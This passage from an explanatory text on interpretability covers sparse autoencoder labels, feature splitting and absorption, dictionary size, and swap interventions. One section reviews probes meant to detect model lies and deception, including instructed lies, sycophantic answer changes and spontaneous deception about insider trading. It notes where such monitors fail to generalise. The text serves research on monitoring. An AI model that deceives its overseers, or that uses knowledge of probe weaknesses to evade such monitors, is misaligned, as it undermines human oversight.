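Larger dictionaries were harder to label. With Puri and colleagues' own labels, average clarity fell from 0.57 for SAEs with about 16,000 latents to 0.46 for those with about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that the larger dictionary divides concepts too finely for the labelling model to describe the differences. If so, the labels are too broad. But a label can also have low clarity because the latent doesn't fire reliably on what it seems to track.

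### When the latent itself is unreliable

Testing a latent without using its label helps distinguish a bad label from an unreliable latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives a language model four passages that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, and asks it to pick the odd one out. All four come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activity, so the researchers can see whether weak firings have as much in common as strong ones. If the model can't pick the odd one out, it may be that no single label fits the latent.

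Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ask the reverse question of how often a latent activates on new text of the same kind as its known examples, which they call its sensitivity. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts from two million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Ten were the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly, and five were sampled from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar texts, then counted how many activated the latent. For a latent whose examples mention watermelons, one of the new texts was about a watermelon-eating competition. They left labels out of the prompt because in early trials automatic labels made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they think the labels were sometimes too general.

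They sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in the text and still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened excerpts. Most of these were sensitive. But of the 1,347 with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 with at most 0.2.

About 6% of the latents that looked easiest to interpret missed at least half of the new texts. Each was tested on only ten texts, so some of these 82 probably scored low by chance. A latent that fires on 80% of such texts has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so the 23 that scored that low are hard to explain by chance. The true share could also be higher than 6%, because the filters removed rare latents and those that need a long context.

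Poor imitation of a latent's known examples can't explain most of the texts' failures to activate it. People compared 102 texts with a latent's known examples without being told where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate the latent, and judged only one failed text unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or weakly related, so they were paying attention. The groups are too small to rule out a real difference of around 20 percentage points between the failed texts and those that activated the latent.

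Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The filters removed 79% of latents from the larger SAEs and 51% from the smaller ones, so the two groups aren't quite comparable. But the decline remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents its content in those cases.

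A researcher who finds low sensitivity shouldn't narrow the label just to raise its precision. If a "watermelon" latent misses watermelons at random, no narrower phrase will describe what it catches, so it is better to keep the label and report how often the latent fires. But the misses may not be random. The people in the human check could only say that two texts looked alike to them, and a latent can depend on a difference that people don't notice, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did when they learned to find yellow lines through a single colour grid. A researcher can check for this with little effort by sorting the texts by whether they activated the latent and looking for differences between the two groups.

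### The code error latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* contains a good example of testing a label by hand. In the study's automatic check, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 firings of a latent by how well they fit its label. This measures recall, and the team acknowledged that they found the reverse harder to measure. For one latent, they supplied some of the missing evidence themselves.

The latent fired on a short Python program that was supposed to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but misspelt the second as "rihgt". It could have been tracking anything from misspelt variables in Python to mistakes in general, so the team chose inputs that would distinguish between these descriptions.

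| Input | Descriptions it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in the programming languages C and Scheme | "typos in Python" and "typos in code" | Fires |
| The same misspelling in English walking directions | "typos in code" and "typos" | Silent |
| Division by zero and invalid input to a function, both in Python | "typos in code" and "errors in code" | Fires |

The first and third tests support a broader label, and the second limits how broad it can be. The walking directions are an especially good near miss because they contain the same misspelling, so the context must be why the latent doesn't fire on them. The team also looked through passages on which the latent did fire and found many other kinds of bug, including adding a word to a number and asserting that 1 equals 2. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code.

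They didn't claim that the latent covers all errors in code, and they suspected that other latents represent other kinds. In terms of the table for "stop", these tests give good evidence that "errors in code" has high recall but little evidence about its precision. Measuring its precision would require a large collection of bugs not drawn from the latent's own firings.

At least one other description fits the results. Several of the passages contain something that makes a program crash or report a failure, and one just shows a program exiting with an error code. The latent could therefore track "signs that a program will fail" instead of "errors in code". Testing it on a function called "add" that subtracts would distinguish the two, because the function contains an error but runs without crashing or reporting a failure.

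Labels for more abstract properties need the same treatment. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, 2026) argue that latents which seem to track reasoning may instead track words that tend to accompany it. They test this by inserting such words into text and by having a language model search for counterexamples. For instance, if adding "therefore" to a recipe makes a "reasoning" latent fire, "reasoning" is the wrong label.

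### Does a truth probe detect truth?

Probes need labels just as latents do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a model's internal activity for true and false sentences, finds that it separates them, and calls it a truth probe. She has only shown that it separates those sentences, and the two groups may differ in more than truth.

Negation was an early test of whether probes track truth. A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could separate them by whether the city and country go together. It would then get "Paris is not in France" wrong, because the names match but the sentence is false. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and Bürger and colleagues later explained such failures by showing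 that truth occupied two dimensions of the model's activity instead of one.

Ying and colleagues then ran a much wider test, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. They measured success by the chance that a probe ranks a random true or honest example above a random false or dishonest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

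They did not carry over to two kinds of lying. In the first, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer after a supposed expert preferred a different one. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie in this case, because the user expected a false one. Scores on both were around 0.55.

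A probe that tracked literal truth should score far below 0.5 on the second test, where true statements count as lies. A score of about 0.55 therefore suggests that the probe tracked neither literal truth nor honesty reliably once the prompt asked for pretence. The first test depends on the model having believed its original answer. A model that defers to someone with a PhD may have changed its mind, in which case it isn't lying and the probe would be right not to flag its answer.

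A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lying together did well on all of them. So the model's activity contains a broad distinction between honest and dishonest text, though a probe trained on only one kind may not detect it. Ying and colleagues also found narrow distinctions. They removed the directions that worked across all kinds, then those that several kinds shared, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on their own kind of statement but were close to chance on the others. The same model therefore has both broad and narrow representations of truth.

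How well a probe carries over depends on how closely its direction matches that of a probe trained on the new kind of statement. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ records how the test data vary, Ying and colleagues measure the match by

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

One measure of similarity between probes ignores directions in which the data hardly vary. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between them. But it can't predict whether a probe will fail on a new kind of lie, because it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

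Success across subjects can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for a small language model, trained on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject (geography, science or history). It worked perfectly on the other two subjects. But the lies in all three followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that instead. Changing the subject while keeping the format rules out the label "lies about geography" but does not rule out "text in this format".

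Other researchers vary the circumstances of the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to deceive or be honest, then tested them in cases where models deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. It also cites work from 2026 which found that different types of deception had different representations, though these sometimes overlapped heavily. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) says research has found that such probes perform strongly in several settings, but are not robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

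*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) sets out a test that avoids some of these problems. It counts a reply as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right, which excludes honest mistakes. No statement appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which statements are false. The test also includes types of lie that were absent from each probe's training data. Only one of the four models has data for all three of these types, so for the other models the label "detects lies" would be broader than the test can support. "Detects instructed lies about factual statements" would be safer, and any other type of lie could be added once the probe has passed a test on it.

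## How the size of a dictionary sets the level of description

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its number of latents, or dictionary size, in advance. With a few hundred latents she may find one for punctuation, while with a hundred thousand she may find separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. Every label could have high precision and recall, and she still wouldn't know whether the level of description came from the model or from her choice of dictionary size.

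In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model. One latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one as firing on letters in base64, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

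The three finer latents may be the model's real features, in which case the model treats these kinds of base64 differently and the smaller dictionary had too few latents to show it. They may instead be by-products of the sparsity penalty, which can be lower for a divided description even if the model represents only "base64". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

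The penalty can cause a dictionary to split features that have no finer parts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clouds of points, which gave exactly two features to find. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE spread a property of the language model GPT-2 small over at least ten latents, although the property, which concerned position in a sentence, had only two values. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

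The base64 latents are much easier to describe than those ten, which is some reason to think the model distinguishes them. But letters and digits differ in the input, so an SAE could separate them whether or not the model used the difference.

### How the penalty makes a latent go silent

Splitting is fairly harmless if the finer latents together cover everything the broad one did. The sparsity penalty can also leave a broad latent in place but stop it from firing on some of its cases, which is harder to notice.

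Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and "is the word *short*" by a direction $w$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Since "short" starts with S, the model's activity on that word is $s + w$. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs this with two activations of 1, so the penalty applies to a summed activation of 2.

Now let a single latent write both features at once, along the direction

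$$d = \frac{s + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An activation of $\sqrt{2}$ on this latent gives $\sqrt{2}\,d = s + w$, the same reconstruction, but the summed activation is only about 1.41. The training objective therefore favours the combined latent, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The encoder can do this by reading along $s - w$ instead of $s$. On "sun", which has only the first feature, the reading is $(s - w)\cdot s = 1$. On "short" it is $(s - w)\cdot(s + w) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

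This is feature absorption. The general latent now fires on every word starting with S except "short", whose own latent also encodes "starts with S".

The division by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the direction at length 1. SAEs with this kind of penalty usually fix the length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making directions longer and activations smaller. The proof in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) leaves the lengths free, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. The same incentive exists in SAEs that limit how many latents can fire instead of penalising their summed activation, since one latent can replace two.

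The two features needn't be equally strong. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that if "starts with S" is $c$ times as strong as "short", the penalty falls from $1 + c$ to $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, which is lower for any positive $c$.

An SAE can absorb the "starts with S" feature into a latent for "short" only if it has a latent for "short". A small dictionary has too few latents to give single words their own, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on every word that starts with S. As the dictionary grows, more of these words get their own latents, and the "starts with S" latent may fail to fire on some of them.

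Chanin and colleagues checked that training does this by building data from four features whose directions they knew. One feature was present in 25% of examples and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. The team then made the second feature appear only when the first did, and changed nothing else. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features. The other two latents stayed correct.

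The gap is not always total. In a further experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, and the SAE gave these activations:

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The combined latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent fires weakly to correct for the difference. A researcher who ignores weak activity would consider the general latent inactive in all three lower rows, while one who counts any activity would consider it active in two of them.

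### The word "short" in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that Google had already trained on it. They chose the first letter of a word as the feature to study because they knew the correct answers. Their prompts gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe to read the first letter from the model's activity, then looked for the latent that best matched the probe for each letter.

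In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on every word in a sample list of S-words except "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" instead, and also on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Latent 1085 points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its similarity to the probe was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and latent 6510's was about five times higher. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it added roughly as much "starts with S" as latent 6510 adds on those words.

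To find out whether the model used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model still favoured "S" over the other letters. Shi and colleagues report that zeroing latent 1085 lowered the model's score for "S", relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. This doesn't show which part of latent 1085 mattered, because the latent presumably also carries the meaning of the word. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe and then zeroed the latent again. The effect disappeared, so the model was getting "starts with S" from a latent that people would label "short".

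A researcher who saw only latent 6510's misses might narrow its label to "some words that start with S". That label would fit the latent but describe the model poorly, because the model represents the first letter of "short" just as it does for other words.

The team then measured how common absorption was. They took words that the probe got right and the main latents missed, and counted a case as absorption only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% of the words that the probe got right. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the rule excludes words where several latents share the first letter and words where the main latent fires weakly. However, Chanin and colleagues set the rule's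 thresholds by hand, nobody has estimated its false-positive rate, and the task is only spelling.

When a broad feature splits into narrower latents, the narrower ones sometimes cover it completely. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". They detected the split by training a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two. Adding the second latent improved the F1 score markedly for L but made little difference for N. They saw no harm in the split, since both latents were easy to identify and either the broad or the narrow description could be more useful.

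### What a larger dictionary adds

Absorption and splitting redistribute what a smaller dictionary already had, but a larger dictionary may also represent things that the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish new information from redistributed information. They add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and check how well the smaller one rebuilds the model's activity. If the error falls, the latent added new information, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and replace the smaller SAE's version with it instead of adding it.

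Trying every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut and compared the latents' directions. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 in GPT-2 small, or below 0.4 in Gemma. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the share of novel latents depends partly on that choice.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on text where this latent was silent and 3.29 where it fired. The larger SAE's error also rose where it fired, but by half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something about "make sure", which a by-product of the penalty wouldn't explain.

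So both readings of the base64 case describe real effects. Larger dictionaries pick up information that smaller ones miss, and they also re-encode information the smaller ones already capture so that fewer latents fire at once.

Larger SAEs also seem to combine latents, which is called feature composition. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one. If the features are equally strong, the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as it does for "short", even though colour and shape are independent.

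Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes separately takes 200 latents, while representing every combination takes 10,000, so only a large dictionary has room for many combinations. A researcher with such a dictionary could find latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" but none for "blue", and wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of the colour.

To see what a combined latent contains, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's latent directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them on average to rebuild each of the original SAE's 49,152 directions. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating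 systems and Californian cities.

They checked these breakdowns by showing a language model the descriptions of the parts and asking which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the same model. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may well contain something that its parts don't. A model with a feature for Einstein himself might also place that feature near "scientist" and "German" because the ideas are related, and the breakdown would look much the same.

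Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They advise trying several sizes and seeing which suits the task. Someone who wants to make a model forget chemistry will probably want broader latents than someone studying how it represents sodium. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't identify the right size for a given task, and they studied only two language models and no very large sparse autoencoders.

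### The opposite error in small dictionaries

A small dictionary is also an unreliable way to find broad features, because if it has fewer latents than the model has features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues call this hedging, a term from later work by Chanin and others. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty.

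Suppose an SAE has only one latent to represent two features, "punctuation" and "comma", which are at right angles and each have strength 1. Every comma has both features, other marks have only the first, and half the marks are commas. If the latent points exactly along "punctuation", it reconstructs the other marks perfectly but misses the "comma" feature on every comma, so the average squared error is 0.5. If it leans 32 degrees towards "comma", the error is 0.28 on other marks and 0.11 on commas, which averages 0.19. Training therefore favours the mixture, ignoring the sparsity penalty.

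This latent fires on all punctuation, with an activation of 1.38 on commas and 0.85 on other marks. Its strongest activations would all be on commas, so a researcher who labelled it from those would call it a comma detector. When it fires on a question mark, it also adds a small comma component to the reconstruction.

Whether such a latent is a mistake depends on the model. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge features that often occur together, and a merged latent would then describe that model correctly.

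The number of latents that fire at once also affects the level of description. Chanin and colleagues found that when few could fire, the latents that track a word's first letter rarely fired on words without that letter at the start, but missed many words with it. When many could fire, they fired on more words of both kinds. Dictionaries of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless about the same number of latents fire in each.

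### Dictionaries with several levels

One remedy is to train several dictionary sizes at once. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, training asks the first few latents to rebuild the model's activity alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the error is

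$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

with one term for each group. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not. If the first latent goes silent on "short", nothing else in its group can supply the missing $s$, so the squared error for that group rises by 1. The saving from absorption was 2 minus 1.41, or 0.59, times the weight $\lambda$ on the sparsity penalty. Absorption would then pay only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7, and Chanin and colleagues' artificial example used 0.00003.

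Nested training works well against absorption. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to about 65,000 made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka, which uses nested training. At the larger size, Matryoshka also came first on five of the eight measures, but it was only average at rebuilding the activity with few latents.

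The Matryoshka design still leaves the choice of level to the researcher, who decides how large each group is. The smallest group is also a small dictionary, so it should be prone to hedging. Shi and colleagues mention an artificial test in which all features occurred at a constant rate, where an ordinary design recovered 99.9% of them and Matryoshka recovered 0.03%. This test is very unfavourable to a method designed to learn common, general features first, but it shows that nesting can impose levels on data that have none.

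Martin-Linares and Ling add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or combine several features, and that different training runs may not find the same ones. To get a more stable set, they repeatedly trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents, kept the early latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and started again with those latents' encoder directions fixed. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. SAEs built around these did better on several of SAEBench's measures.

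*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each specific latent has a parent and can fire only when its parent does. If the "starts with S" latent is the parent of the "short" latent, it must fire whenever the "short" latent does. However, each latent has only one parent. "Short" starts with S and also describes size, so if the tree places its latent under one of these features, the SAE could still absorb the other.

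Firing together is weak evidence that two latents are parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that fired on about 20% of all words, so by that test it was the parent of almost every other latent. Another latent fired on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child because the time latent happened to fire weakly on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to point along the direction of the child's concept, which they find by training a probe.

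On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and slightly worse on composition. They produced many more pairs that met both conditions, but that comparison favours them somewhat because Cao and colleagues designed the training to satisfy those conditions. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents, which never fire, because a latent with an inactive parent can't do anything.

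### Choosing a size by description length

In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed treating an SAE as a way to compress a model's activity and judging it by description length, the number of bits needed to write the activity down. A sparsity penalty increases only with the latents that fire, while description length also increases with the number of latents available to choose from.

Identifying a latent that fired takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 16 bits in one of 65,536. If 50 latents fire on each word in the smaller dictionary, identifying them takes 700 bits. The larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if 43 or fewer fire on each word, leaving aside the bits needed to record how strongly each fires.

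Description length also removes the advantage of the "blue square" latent. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes

$$\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17$$

bits, exactly as many as naming one of nine combinations. If every feature is either absent or present at full strength, the combined dictionary saves nothing per picture, and it has nine directions to store instead of six. If blue squares were far more common than the separate rates of blue things and squares would suggest, a latent for them could be worth its cost. So could a latent for a common phrase such as "make sure".

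The description-length criterion gives a reason to stop adding latents, which a sparsity penalty alone doesn't. The result still depends on how precisely the researcher records activations and how much reconstruction error she accepts. Recording activations to ten decimal places takes more bits per firing than rounding them, and so favours larger dictionaries. The shortest description of a model's activity also needn't use the same units as the model.

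### When two latents count as the same

Comparing dictionaries means deciding which latents in one correspond to which in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure this: whether two latents write in similar directions, whether they fire on similar inputs, and whether removing them has similar effects on the model's output. The three measures can give completely different results.

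Two latents can write in the same direction but never fire together, for example if one fires when a feature is weak and the other when it is strong. Their similarity of direction is then 1 and their similarity of firing is 0. Two latents that always fire together can also write at right angles to each other. A latent's effects depend on the rest of the model. If later layers respond only to the small difference between two nearly parallel directions, the latents that write in those directions have opposite effects.

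Feature splitting is a mild case of the same disagreement. Suppose a "comma" latent in a large dictionary fires exactly as a "punctuation" latent in a small one does, but only on commas, and writes in the same direction. Suvorikova and colleagues measure similarity of firing by

$$\frac{E[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\;E[f_k^2]}}$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the two activations and $E$ is the average over inputs. They call the average squared activation a latent's energy. If the child has a share $q$ of the parent's energy $m$, the top of the fraction is $qm$ and the bottom is $\sqrt{m \cdot qm}$, so the similarity is $\sqrt{q}$. A child with a quarter of its parent's energy therefore has a firing similarity of 0.5, although its direction similarity is 1. A researcher who required a firing similarity of 0.7 would miss any child with less than 49% of its parent's energy, and might report a mere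 split as a new feature.

After absorption, latents can look more like their original versions than they are. If a general latent loses 19% of its energy to more specific ones, its firing similarity to the original is still 0.9. The specific latent fires exactly when it did before, so its firing similarity is 1. If the two features are equally strong, the specific latent's direction similarity to its original version is 0.71, just high enough to pass Leask and colleagues' threshold for GPT-2.

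A single similarity score can't show which of two latents is broader. Suvorikova and colleagues instead match the energy of two whole dictionaries, assigning each latent's share to the latents in the other dictionary that fire most like it. In two small SAEs trained on the same model of children's stories, they compared a pair of latents that both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's share went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's share. The second appears to do everything the first does and more. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such figures don't establish that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect.

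### A check before calling a concept narrow or broad

A researcher can guard against most of these errors by comparing several dictionary sizes with a probe trained on examples she has labelled herself. The probe doesn't depend on a dictionary, so it gives her a fixed standard. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE had a latent that identified first letters as well as the probe did. Shi and colleagues report that in models trained to play chess, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on a test of how well single latents identified features of the board, while probes scored 0.98.

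Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents punctuation in general or only particular marks. A probe trained on every mark could succeed by adding up separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, so she should leave question marks out of training and test on them. If the probe detects them, the model's activity has something in common across the marks.

Next, she takes at least three SAEs of different sizes from the same place in the model, with about the same number of latents firing in each. In each SAE, she finds the latent that best matches the probe, then adds latents one at a time to see how many it takes to come close to the probe's score. She also collects the cases the probe gets right and the latents miss, and looks at which latents fire on them instead.

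| What she finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The probe recognises question marks. One latent is enough in the small SAE, and the larger ones need several. | The concept is broad, and the larger SAEs split it. |
| The probe recognises question marks. The best latent misses a few scattered cases, and removing a more specific latent there impairs the model. | The concept is broad, and the SAE absorbed part of it. |
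| The probe fails on question marks, but a separate probe for each mark works. | The concepts are narrow. A "punctuation" latent in the small SAE may be a merger. |
| No probe works, even for single marks. | The model may not represent punctuation at this point, whatever the latents suggest. |

The probe needs its own check because it can succeed by using something that merely accompanies the concept. In the chess study, probes scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, even on an untrained network with random weights. Castling rights correlate with the number of moves played and the way the moves are written, so a probe could predict them even if the model doesn't represent the board. If she runs her punctuation probe on an untrained copy of the model and it does nearly as well, its success is no evidence that the model learned a concept of punctuation at either level.

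## Testing by intervening inside the model

Even a probe that passes its checks can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects. To find that out, a researcher has to change the model's activity and watch the output.

The simplest intervention is to switch a unit off. Suppose a researcher sets a unit to zero while the model reads sentences with commas, and the model gets worse at predicting the next word. The unit evidently matters on those sentences, but this doesn't show whether the unit tracks commas specifically or punctuation in general, because either description would predict this result.

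Testing the unit on question marks as well may not settle which description is right. If switching it off also hurts performance there, the model may be using the unit to recognise punctuation in general or to distinguish one mark from another. Switching a unit off removes everything it carries, so the damage doesn't show which part mattered. This is why Chanin and colleagues had to test the first-letter part of their "short" latent separately.

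### Swapping activity between matched inputs

In a swap test, the researcher chooses two inputs that share the broad description but not the narrow one, such as a sentence with a comma and the same sentence with a question mark. She then replaces the unit's activity on the comma with its activity on the question mark and leaves everything else unchanged. If the unit signals only that punctuation is present, the two activities are equivalent and the output should stay the same. If it signals a comma specifically, the output should change.

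She also needs two other swaps for comparison:

| What replaces the unit's activity on a comma | "Punctuation" predicts | "Comma" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Its activity on a comma in another sentence | No change | No change |
| Its activity on a question mark | No change | Change |
| Its activity on an ordinary word | Change | Change |

Only the middle row distinguishes between the two descriptions. The top row measures how much the output changes just because the activity came from another sentence. The bottom row shows whether a swap at this place can affect the output at all. If it can't, a lack of change in the middle row is no evidence for "punctuation".

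The direction of the change also matters. If the "comma" description is right, the output should move towards what the model produces when there is no comma. A swap that only makes the output worse could have done so by disrupting the model. Swapping a full stop for a question mark is also useful, because both descriptions predict no change in the output. If the output does change, the unit carries information about which mark is present, and neither description is adequate.

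### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When it was elsewhere in later tests, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

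Mini and colleagues first checked whether they could predict if the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at a point they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. The greater each distance was, the less likely the network was to go to the cheese.

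"Seeks cheese" therefore needs a condition, something like "when the cheese is close enough". Without one, it implies that the network will go to the cheese wherever the cheese is. The straight-line distance is a surprising part of the condition, because an efficient cheese-seeker would respond only to the number of steps. But the evidence for including it is weak. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for the distance from the cheese to the corner. Even with all three distances, the prediction was wrong in more than one maze in six, so the full condition is still unknown.

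About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each of which works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high values followed the cheese when it was moved. To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' activity with the activity the network produced in a second maze, which had different walls. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

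The 11% in the top row of the table comes from swapping in activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Without this comparison, we might attribute the whole 40% to the cheese's position, although the two mazes also had different walls and any foreign activity might disrupt the network. The cheese's position accounts for the difference of 29 points, give or take about 8 for sampling error. The 11% also counts against the simplest label for the channels. If they carried only the cheese's position, this swap should have changed nothing. Either they carry something else that affects the network's moves, or the swap itself disrupts the network.

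A second measurement gave the label less support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the network's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and also swapped 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that seem to track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

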